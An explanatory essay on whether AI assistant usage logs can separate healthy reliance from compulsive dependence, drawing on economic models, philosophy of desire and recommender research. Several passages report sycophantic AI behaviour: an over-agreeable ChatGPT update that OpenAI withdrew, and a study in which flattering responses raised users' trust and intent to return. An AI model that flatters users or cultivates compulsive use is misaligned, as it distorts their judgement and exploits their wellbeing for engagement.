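# Can Usage Logs Tell Healthy Reliance on an AI Assistant from Compulsive Dependence?

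## What do usage logs record, and why might someone keep coming back?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that run these services keep usage logs, which record who used the service, when and for how long. A company may also store transcripts of conversations, but these are separate from usage logs in the plain sense. Companies use the logs to plan capacity, send bills and judge whether people find the product worth having. That last use relies on the inference that somebody who keeps coming back must be getting something out of it.

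That is often right, but people also go back to things they wish they could leave alone. It is hard to separate healthy reliance, which is repeated use that rests on well-founded trust, from compulsive dependence, which is repeated use that a person has trouble controlling and that continues despite little benefit or some harm. Whether a log can separate them depends on what it records, and logs record rather little.

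### From log rows to headline numbers

Here is the complete April log of an invented service that opened on the first of the month.

| Account | Date | Start | End | Messages | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1207 | 1 April | 08:12 | 08:19 | 5 | phone |
| 3318 | 1 April | 13:02 | 13:04 | 1 | laptop |
| 1207 | 1 April | 21:40 | 22:05 | 14 | phone |
| 1207 | 2 April | 08:10 | 08:16 | 4 | phone |
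| 4450 | 2 April | 19:30 | 20:45 | 38 | laptop |
| 1207 | 9 April | 08:15 | 08:21 | 5 | phone |
| 4450 | 10 April | 19:10 | 19:50 | 21 | laptop |

Each row is a session, one continuous stretch of use. Someone has to decide what counts as continuous, usually by choosing how long a gap ends a session. If the owner of account 4450 stops for forty minutes to cook dinner and then resumes, the log will show two sessions with a thirty-minute limit but only one with an hour limit. A return visit is a new session by someone who has used the service before, so the limit also affects the number of return visits. This log has seven sessions, of which three are first sessions and four are return visits.

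Daily active users are the different accounts that appear on a given day. On 1 April there were two, although there were three sessions. Monthly active users are the different accounts that appear in a month, here three. Retention is the share of users who are still returning after a given period. Two of the three accounts came back a week or more after their first session, so retention after a week is two thirds. (An account is not quite a person: a couple may share one, and one person may hold two.)

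Product teams often divide the average number of daily users by the number of monthly users and call the result "stickiness". For a fixed group of people, this ratio is the average share of days on which a member used the product. Neither the ratio nor the log entries behind it show why people came. Account 3318 sent one message, stayed two minutes and never returned. Its owner may have got the right answer or may have given up in disgust.

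### Four people with the same month

Now take four invented people, each active on 22 of 30 days.

Ruth keeps the books for several small firms and asks the assistant about tax rules. For the first few months, she checked every answer against the official guidance. The answers matched, and now she checks only occasionally.

Owen asks an AI assistant whether a twinge in his chest could be a heart problem. He already has an answer and a clear scan from the hospital, but he asks again, sometimes within the hour. He has tried to stop but hasn't been able to.

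Teresa moved to a new town after her husband died and knows nobody there. In the evenings she tells the assistant about her day.

Karim translates technical manuals. He has two years of glossaries, finished jobs and past conversations in his account. He thinks a rival service now translates better, but moving everything would take him two weeks of work.

The four users have 88 active days between them, an average of about 2.9 daily users out of four monthly users, so stickiness is 73 per cent. If all four are still active in the last week, retention is 100 per cent. Both figures would look good to a product manager. The users' sessions may well differ in timing and length, but they don't have to just because the users have different reasons for coming back. A bookkeeper near a tax deadline also works late and checks things repeatedly. Since each reason can produce the same pattern of visits,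 that pattern alone is not enough to identify the reason.

Ruth and Owen still have different reasons for coming back. Ruth's is warranted trust, which means she trusts the assistant because it is in fact reliable for her purpose. Owen's is compulsion, which means he has trouble controlling the habit and it continues while doing him little good. Someone who gets little from the assistant but could easily stop using it is wasting time but isn't compulsive.

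Teresa keeps using the assistant because she is lonely and has a poor outside option, which is economists' term for the best thing she could do instead, including turning to other people. The assistant does not have to be especially good for her to prefer it to an empty evening. Karim keeps using it because of lock-in. He stays because of switching costs, the time, money, data or familiarity he would lose by moving, rather than the quality of the service.

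Each person's visits would fall off for a different reason. Ruth would have to notice that the assistant had gotten worse at tax. Teresa would have to find company, and Karim would need a tool that moves his files. Owen would have to find it easier to stop; worse answers might not reduce his visits and might even make him ask more. Real people will often have several of these reasons at once, which makes the question harder than these four cases suggest. A lonely person with years of conversations stored in one place might lose either reason for returning and still keep coming back for the other.

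### What makes trust warranted

The definition of Ruth's case comes from a computer science paper, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), which uses the word "contract" for an explicit or implicit expectation about what a system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil it. A person trusts the system if she believes it can fulfil the contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Trust in this sense requires a perceived risk, so a person who already knows the answer and asks for amusement is not trusting the system. Trust is also specific to each contract, so Ruth may be right to trust the assistant about tax and wrong to trust it about her knee.

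People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system, and adds that trustworthiness isn't the only thing that affects whether people trust. Jacovi and colleagues contribute a causal test, in which trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it. Changing the system's ability to keep the contract would then, at least in theory, change the person's trust.

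Their example is a system with a professional-looking interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but neither causes the other. If a user trusts the predictions because of the interface, making the model worse would not reduce that trust, so the trust is unwarranted. This is true even when the model is excellent, in which case the user avoids harm only by luck. This is a practical worry, and they cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

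Warranted trust can come from seeing how the system reasons and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning, or from the system's record. Ruth's trust is of the second kind. It rests on a few months of checked answers, and it is only as good as her checking was. Tax mistakes can take a year to surface, so even a user's warranted trust may be slow to change when the system does.

Jacovi and colleagues state that measuring whether someone trusts a system cannot show whether the trust is warranted. They propose measuring the trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an all-knowing substitute, and then measuring the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A usage log is even less direct evidence of warranted trust than these measurements, because it counts visits and people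 can visit for other reasons. Karim, for example, visits the service without trusting it more than its rival.

Unwarranted trust may also bring people back, or at least make them say they will return. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. Participants rated flattering, over-agreeable AI responses as more trustworthy and said they were likelier to return to such an AI with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were in the right in the dispute at hand. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual visits, but unwarranted trust is a fifth reason for returning that could easily be mistaken for Ruth's.

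### Reliance, attachment and frequency

None of this makes reliance suspect. Ruth relies on the assistant as she relies on a calculator, and would do her job worse without it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, gives a usable criterion: acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The same request would look different if that person had said they wanted to become a better programmer. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so whether it is a problem depends on the person's own aims.

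Teresa may also be attached to the assistant and look forward to the evening, which alone does her no harm. The constitution advises that Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. That support becomes harmful when it is compulsive, crowds out everyone else or weakens a person's ability to run their own life, which is usually called emotional overreliance. Teresa might be heading toward that, or she might equally be getting through a bad winter.

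People may use an assistant often because they have many everyday tasks. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a large study of consumer use from September 2025, found that most conversations concern such tasks. Long sessions are ambiguous too. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that under 2 per cent of teenagers interact with the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. This figure is useful because the average of under 15 minutes a day would hide these users. But a teenager might spend three hours on a history project or because they are having a very bad night, and session length alone doesn't show which.

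### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said about returning

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success and says it cares more whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly because, it says, a returning user must find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI is open about its commercial reasoning, which is that if the product really helps, people will want more of it and keep subscribing, so the company's interests and the user's coincide.

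The claim is modest in that OpenAI pays attention to return visits alongside other things, and says in the same statement that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The claim's strength depends on what "useful" means. "Useful enough to come back to" could mean only that people do come back, which is true of Owen, but we learn nothing from it. It could also mean that the product does people good, but then OpenAI needs a further premise, that people seldom return for other reasons, and it gives no argument for that premise in the statement.

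OpenAI plainly knows that people also come back for other reasons. It acknowledges there that it withdrew an update from earlier in 2025 that had made the model too agreeable, and that it was working to measure long-term usefulness and not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also admits that its 4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Logs record session length, but a reminder triggered by length alone would reach Ruth at the end of the tax year as readily as Owen.

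Anthropic's constitution, published on 21 January 2026, warns in its discussion of helpfulness that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest at long-term cost, and gives media and applications designed for engagement as examples. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Askell and colleagues write that people return to such friends "because they provide real positive value in our lives", not from compulsion. By this standard, whether a return visit is good or bad depends on the user's reason for it.

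This seems right, but compulsion and real value are not the only reasons people come back. Karim feels no compulsion; he stays because leaving would be hard. Teresa probably does get real value, though part of it reflects how little else she has. The passage also expresses the hope that people will leave their conversations feeling better off, and Owen does feel better after each one, for about ten minutes. Whether he endorses his use on reflection is a safer test, because on a calm day he would say he wants to stop.

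The two companies differ on what a return visit shows. OpenAI treats it as a sign of usefulness, while on Anthropic's account one would first have to know why the person came. These positions do not directly contradict each other, because OpenAI was explaining what it measures and the constitution is guidance for how a model should behave. The constitution's passage on engagement does not specify which numbers Anthropic tracks. Neither company has defended compulsive use.

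Both companies have published more since. At the end of November 2026, the live page of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* still opened with the January preface and no notice of a revision. The preface calls the document the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. OpenAI has changed more, at least in its language about how its models should behave. In October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of that behaviour, around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

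The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that comes close to Anthropic's test. The model should consider what a user might regret on reflection and help the user think it over, without treating its prediction of what the user will conclude as the user's decision. Under that guidance, the model could point out to Owen that he has asked before, and would leave the next step to him.

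Guidance of this kind governs what the model does in a conversation, so it can change even if the company keeps the same measures. OpenAI seems to interpret those measures in 2026 much as it did in 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) uses aggregated usage data to show that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time, and describes this as adoption "deepening".

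## Why can trust and compulsion leave the same record?

### Two addicts who act alike

Harry Frankfurt described a version of this problem in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He imagined two drug addicts who both crave the drug and both take it. One hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. The other is delighted with his and, according to the summary in *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if he ever lost it.

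Frankfurt distinguishes a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, from a second-order volition, which is a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. His willing and unwilling addicts have the same craving and act on it every time. The willing addict wants the craving to lead to action and the unwilling addict wants it not to, but a list of doses and times would be the same for both. Frankfurt also describes a third addict, the "wanton", who has the craving but no view about whether it should lead to action. Many people probably have no settled view about their own habits either.

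Owen, who keeps asking about his heart and has tried to stop, is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Ruth the bookkeeper isn't quite like the willing addict, because she could stop tomorrow. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that both addicts lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express who they are. Someone who could not stop consulting an assistant, and was glad of it, might well endorse the habit on reflection and so pass the test in Anthropic's constitution. Whether a person could stop is therefore a separate question from whether they want to, and we can't answer either from a list of visits.

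Asking people what they want to want provides a kind of evidence that the log lacks, but that evidence is fallible. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objects that second-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority unless the person also identifies with them. Owen's wish to stop might be his considered view, or it might be embarrassment at what his family thinks. Watson also raises the case of the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose conditioning might have supplied their second-order volitions along with everything else.

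### Four sums with the same answer

A small calculation shows how the reasons drop out of the record. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a person returns whenever

value + impulse + switching cost > outside option

Value is the good the visit does. Impulse is the pull of habit, which prompts the person to visit without doing any good. The surplus is the left side minus the right.

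| Person | Reason | Value | Impulse | Switching cost | Outside option | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | trust | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Owen | compulsion | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Teresa | loneliness | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Karim | lock-in | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All four return, and if a bigger surplus brings more frequent visits, they return equally often. The log records only how often they return, which at best gives an analyst one number from which to work out four unknowns. Statisticians and economists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two different explanations predict exactly the same data. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, even if the log covers ten years instead of one month.

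However, the four users are not equally well off. Ruth gets 5 from the assistant, and her next best option would give her 3. Owen gets 1 and gives up 3, so each visit leaves him worse off by 2. Teresa is better off by 2, but only because her alternative is worth nothing. The rival service would give Karim 3 instead of 1, but he would lose 4 by switching, so he is right to stay, though he would be better off if switching were easy. A company that took the surplus as a measure of benefit would be right about two of its four users.

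Adding the terms up is crude, since real motives affect one another and loneliness may well strengthen an impulse. But a more realistic formula would have more unknowns in it, and the log would still supply only the visits. (Changing one term at a time would help, because the four would not all respond to the same change.)

### A session with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) develops the problem more fully for online media. It begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. The company in the paper's model likewise wants only to make users happy, but it misjudges what they want because it sees only what they consume.

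A user in the model goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and has two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe what happens:

- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
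- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- v is the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested.
- W is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere, so it is the outside option for one item.

A session then has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

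expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In the model, system 2 alone decides whether to open the service, so if the utility would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Two hypothetical users each value an item at 2 and the outside option at 1. The first has p = 0 and q = 0.9. Nothing hooks her, her sessions average 10 items, and her utility is 10. The second has p = 0.8 and q = 5/6. On average, she wants 6 items and gains 6 from them, then sits through 4 more that lower her utility by 4. Her sessions also average 10 items, but her utility is 2.

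An analyst with enough sessions could tell these two users apart, because their session lengths have the same average but different distributions. The first user stops after a single item one time in ten, the second only one time in thirty. But other pairs of users can't be distinguished this way. In the model, session length depends on p and q in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. If an item is worth 4, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 has a utility of 14, while a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 has a utility of 2. Both average 6 items, and each possible length has the same probability for both. They are observationally equivalent in the strict sense, so no number of session lengths could tell them apart.

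Suppose the company adjusts its content and keeps whatever makes sessions longer. In the earlier example, where items are worth 2 and q is 5/6, raising p from zero to 6/7 increases the average session from 6 items to 12 but reduces the user's utility from 6 to zero. If the company raises p any further, the user quits, and to anyone watching session lengths, a loyal customer will seem to have left for no reason. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this result is general when only moreishness changes. Sessions get longer as moreishness increases, for as long as the user keeps coming, so they are longest at the point where visiting is no longer worth anything to the user.

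Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the company makes its items better, so that v and q rise while p stays at zero, length and utility rise together. If items become both more enjoyable and more moreish, the two can rise together at first and then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. If p never exceeds 0.1 and every item is worth about 2, their bound on the user's loss is about 0.2.

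Session length can mislead even without compulsion, when content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant that took ten messages to settle what it could have settled in two would lengthen the logged session in the same way.

The model describes feeds, whereas an assistant usually answers and then waits for the user to type, and that pause probably matters. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which the user must pick each next item from several options. There, the forced choice interrupts system 1's control, although previews of the options can restore it. Suggested follow-up questions under an answer might work like those previews, but the paper doesn't test this. Because the paper is theoretical, it shows that long sessions and low benefit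 can occur together, but not how often they do.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

A log of session lengths is limited evidence, and even a richer record of behaviour may not be enough to tell trust from compulsion. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the richest record possible. They suppose that an observer knows what a person would do in every situation and is trying to work out what that person wants.

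Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. A "planner" turns those wants into actions, and it contains all the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. The observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces the behaviour.

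Several explanations predict every one of Owen's visits equally well. Most people would accept the explanation that he wants peace of mind and can't resist a habit that spoils it. But he might want nothing and ask about his heart mechanically. He might want exactly what he does, so that when he asks for the fifth time at eleven at night, asking is what he most values at that moment. Or he might hate everything he does and always choose what he hates.

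The paper's more surprising result is that we can't rule out the silly explanations by preferring simple ones, as scientists usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Given a reasonable programming language, the silly explanations are among the shortest, because each is little more than a description of the behaviour with something trivial attached. Reversing an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. The explanation that Owen wants calm and pursues it badly is about as simple as the explanation that he wants the opposite and has a planner that is reversed to match.

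They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts and when. They don't prove this last step, but they support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that the same person may change their mind about it.

In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning pair. She calls in either case, though for this hand the two aims are exact opposites. Seeing the steps of her reasoning could show which aim she has, but only if we knew what each step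 meant, which is harder to work out for a brain than for a program.

Nobody seriously thinks that Owen wants nothing. People judge each other's motives constantly and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Under the theorem, nobody can infer motives from behaviour without such assumptions, so an analyst who treats a return visit as a sign of either value or compulsion has made one. OpenAI's missing premise, that people seldom return for reasons other than usefulness, is also an assumption of this kind. It may be true of most users, but their visits can't be the evidence for it.

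### What smoking data could not settle

Economists encountered a less absolute form of the problem in real data. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of "rational addiction", in which smokers know that the habit will harm them later and judge the pleasure worth it. Such smokers should cut down when they learn that cigarette prices will soon rise, because smoking less now makes it easier to smoke less later.

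Gruber and Kőszegi tested this with American state cigarette taxes in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001). Many states passed a tax rise at least a month before it took effect, and birth records from 1989 to 1996 gave monthly figures for how much new mothers smoked. Smoking fell after states had passed a rise but before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose over the same period, apparently because people were stocking up, so anyone with only the sales records would have wrongly concluded that smoking had increased.

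So smokers in this group do look ahead. But Gruber and Kőszegi then built a second model, in which smokers look ahead and also have a self-control problem. They give extra weight to the present, so they plan to quit next month but keep smoking when next month comes. These smokers also cut down when a price rise is coming. The two models differ in how strongly smokers should respond to a price rise depending on how far off it is, so in principle data could distinguish them. In practice the data were too noisy. The estimated response to all the announced rises together was only 2.3 times its standard error, and the separate estimates for each distance were too imprecise to compare.

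The two models imply different cigarette taxes. If smokers are rational addicts, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they have a self-control problem, it should also reflect the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Kőszegi value the life lost at about $30 per pack, roughly a hundred times the estimated harm to others. They calculate that even a mild problem, in which smokers discount everything beyond the present month by an extra 10 per cent, makes the best tax at least a dollar a pack higher than it would be for rational addicts, at a time when the average tax was 65 cents.

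Their reasons for preferring the self-control account come mostly from outside the price data. Only 31 per cent of high-school seniors who smoked and expected to stop within five years had done so. More than half of serious attempts to quit failed within a week. Some smokers bet with friends that they would quit, and in one experiment people tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette over their daily limit. Tearing up the money supports the self-control account because someone whose plans and actions agree has no use for a device that only makes smoking less pleasant.

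Gruber and Kőszegi concede that some failed attempts to quit might be experiments to find out how hard quitting is, and they say they have not proved their account. A year later, in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), they judged that the available evidence fit their account at least as well as it fit rational addiction.

A writer for the Cato Institute objected to the policy. He shared the view of smoking that Gruber and Kőszegi attribute to a smoker's future self, but wanted it to be his own free choice and not the product of a tax. His objection is about what governments may do and doesn't challenge the evidence about smokers. It does bear on a weak point, though, because Gruber and Kőszegi decide that the long-run self's preferences are the ones that count, and Kleinberg and colleagues do the same with system 2. Both choices are reasonable, but Watson's question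 about where a second-order desire gets its authority applies to them too.

### What it takes to break the tie

Motives can still be inferred. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) accept the impossibility theorem and look for the fewest extra assumptions needed to get around it. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We don't infer that the student wanted to miss it, because we know that people underestimate how long things take.

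Their approach assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that people are close to optimal at getting what they want, or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can learn from those how the person tends to go wrong.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated agents finding their way around a grid, with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning an agent's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them was inaccurate enough to cancel the gain. They concluded that for the foreseeable future such systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Their learning method has surely dated, but an assumption is still needed because that requirement follows from the theorem.

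For usage logs, the choice of assumption matters more than the method. The assumption that people are close to optimal fits Ruth but is badly wrong for Owen, since it would imply that he likes asking. Knowing what a person wants in some cases is more promising. If Owen has said that he wants to stop, or has broken a limit he set for himself, an analyst can use that as a starting point.

Bias can even be informative if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives the example of an agent whose path has a hole in it. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so its route doesn't reveal its preference. An over-optimistic agent reveals its preference by risking the hole to head for the larger reward. Likewise, Owen's questions make his fear about his heart obvious in a way that a calmer man's silence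 would not, but only to someone who can read them.

Other data can also help distinguish trust from compulsion. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking the number of users alongside session length, because long sessions on a service that fewer and fewer people choose to open point to moreishness. They also suggest asking people after a session how they feel about the time they spent. Such surveys yield far less data than logs, but even a few answers can add a lot, as the two users with swapped values show. In the model, a session of ten items is worth about 24 to the user with q = 0.8 and about 0.3 to the one with q = 0.5. The first user keeps gaining as sessions get longer, while the second does best with three or four items and, beyond ten, would have been better off not starting.

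## Is coming back better evidence of value than staying long?

Return visits may be better evidence of value than long sessions. Once someone is watching a video or having a conversation, the next item is already in front of them. Opening the app usually takes a decision, and people often make it before anything in the app can tempt them. This difference is the best argument for OpenAI's practice of tracking return visits.

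### A choice made beforehand

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, only the reflective system 2 decides whether to open the service, and it accounts for the risk of getting stuck there. It needs to know how much a visit benefits the user on average, but not how hard the content is to stop consuming. A visit therefore means that the user expects a net benefit, which a long session does not guarantee.

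One of the paper's examples shows how much a count of visitors can add. A company makes its content more moreish, and the content also becomes somewhat more valuable as it does so. Users differ in their outside options, which range evenly from 0.5 to 1 per item. Working through the example gives these results:

| Chance that an item hooks the user | Share of users who visit | Items per session | Average gain, counting those who stay away |
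|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 38% | 4.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 6.0 | 0.00 |

A company that looked only at the sessions of its current users would choose the bottom row, where sessions are three times as long as in the top row but almost all users have left. The share of users who visit is a much better warning sign, though it barely changes between the first two rows while the average gain rises by a fifth.

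The few people who still visit in the bottom row have the worst outside options. They each gain about 0.06 per visit, compared with an average of 0.50 in the top row, but they come every time because any positive gain is enough in this model. So even if the premise about system 2 is right, a return visit shows only that visiting is better than the alternative, which for Teresa is an empty evening.

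### Visits that trigger visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) develop the idea into a method for estimating value from visits. They argue that satisfaction affects how often people come, not just whether they come. They also drop the assumption that impulse never starts a visit. Instead, they assume that a useful session raises the chance of another visit long afterward, while a merely tempting one raises it only briefly.

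They describe visits with a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use such processes for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are sessions, and the rate of new sessions at any moment is

rate = m + the sum, over all past sessions, of a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)

where s is the time since the past session in question. The other symbols are:

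- m is the baseline rate of visits that would happen anyway.
- a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of further visits that a session triggers directly, through impulse and through usefulness respectively.
- b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. The model requires b₁ to be larger, so impulse fades faster.

The values a₁ and a₂ depend on how well the session's content matches the user's taste for tempting things and for useful things. Each lies between 0 and 0.5, so that visits don't multiply without limit.

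Two people can make the same number of visits a month on average, even if one returns on impulse and the other because the assistant is useful. This invented example uses the values from the paper's simulations, with time measured in days: m = 0.3, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1. Each session triggers an average of 0.4 further visits, entirely through impulse for the first person and entirely through usefulness for the second. Both average 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5 visits a day, or 15 in a 30-day month. Immediately after a session, impulse adds 1.6 visits a day to the first person's rate, while usefulness adds 0.4 to the second's. A day later, the additions are 0.03 and 0.15, so the first person's visits are more tightly bunched.

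Agarwal and colleagues prove that this process is identifiable, which means that two different sets of values can't produce the same pattern of visits. Their proof relies on an older result that a mixture of exponential decays can be separated in only one way. They also prove that maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, gets as close as one likes to the true values if it has enough data.

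The theorems require that the two effects fade at different speeds and that the content on offer stays the same for at least one stretch of time. The analyst must already have a numerical description of every item, and the items must be varied enough to reveal the user's tastes. Finally, what a session contains must not depend on when the user's earlier visits took place. That last condition fits an assistant badly, because Owen, who keeps asking about his heart, chooses his question according to how long ago he last asked it. A usage log without transcripts also lacks these item descriptions.

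A more basic difficulty is that the method separates a fast effect from a slow one, and the authors chose to label them "impulse" and "usefulness". The method would recover a habit that lasted for months just as accurately and count it as usefulness. Treating the slow effect as usefulness is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. It is a fairly sensible one, and the paper cites studies that found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention. But the paper acknowledges that people may keep returning to a service that doesn't serve their long-term goals, and it leaves out long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with how good the sessions are. The authors expect their method to get the general direction right for large groups, but they don't claim that it can diagnose an individual such as Owen.

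They tested the method only on simulated data. Its estimates improved with more data and were good when the two speeds were 4 and 1. When the speeds were equal, the estimates of what the user found useful and what the user found tempting were badly wrong. This comparison used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user, and a real person visiting ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. They suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help provide enough data but requires knowing which users are similar.

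In another simulation, choosing items by their estimated usefulness earned the highest possible score. Choosing them by engagement lost almost half of that score when the user's two tastes conflicted even slightly. The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these results show that the method works for people who behave that way, but not how many real people do.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a company could maximise daily active users, the simplest return metric, by making each session so engaging that impulse keeps bringing people back. They defend return visits whose effect lasts, and a count of daily users doesn't distinguish those from impulsive visits.

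Later work relies less on returns. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) combines people's choices with their ratings, assuming that people give more weight to real value when they rate something than when they choose it. It also includes outside options, because the available alternatives can change what someone chooses even when the value of each item stays the same. For example, one of the three authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

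### What can start a visit

The argument from the reflective self works only if impulse can prolong a visit but not start one. Kleinberg and colleagues mention an exception, in which people come across a clip shared inside another service and start watching before system 2 can stop them. A phone notification is a milder case, since the user must still tap it but doesn't choose when it arrives.

Habit can probably start a visit too. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, tested 411 people aged 18 to 30 with a reaction-time task. Participants saw a phone showing either a social media logo, such as Instagram's, or an ordinary app icon, such as the one for maps. In one block of trials, they pressed keys to move towards the social media logos and away from the ordinary icons, and in the other block they did the reverse. People who move towards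 a logo faster than towards an ordinary icon are thought to have an automatic pull towards it, whether or not they report one.

The participants as a group showed a strong pull of this kind, and those with a stronger pull reported checking social media more often. This fits the idea that impulse starts visits, though frequent checking might equally have produced the pull. The pull did not predict problematic use, which the study measured by asking about signs such as withdrawal, deception and conflict. Problematic use was associated instead with the urge to check that people consciously reported. So automatic visits aren't necessarily harmful, and most of these young adults seem to have made plenty of them.

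Frequency and duration also seem to have different causes. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, surveyed 411 young adults, possibly the same ones, about ten motives for using social media. Those who checked often mostly wanted social rewards, such as approval, comparison with others and not missing out, or something enjoyable. Time spent was associated with other motives, including expressing oneself, recording one's life and picking fights. The social rewards best explained problematic use and were also among the best predictors of frequent checking. In this survey, frequent checking had more in common with problematic use than long hours did, which weakens the case for treating returns as the safer measure.

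Wadsley and colleagues also discuss why checking becomes habitual. They compare a feed to a slot machine, because it only sometimes contains anything interesting and nobody can predict when, so the next look might always turn something up. An assistant that usually gives a good answer is less like a slot machine than a feed is, but someone who keeps asking for a better version of a poem or picture may be in a similar position to someone checking a feed.

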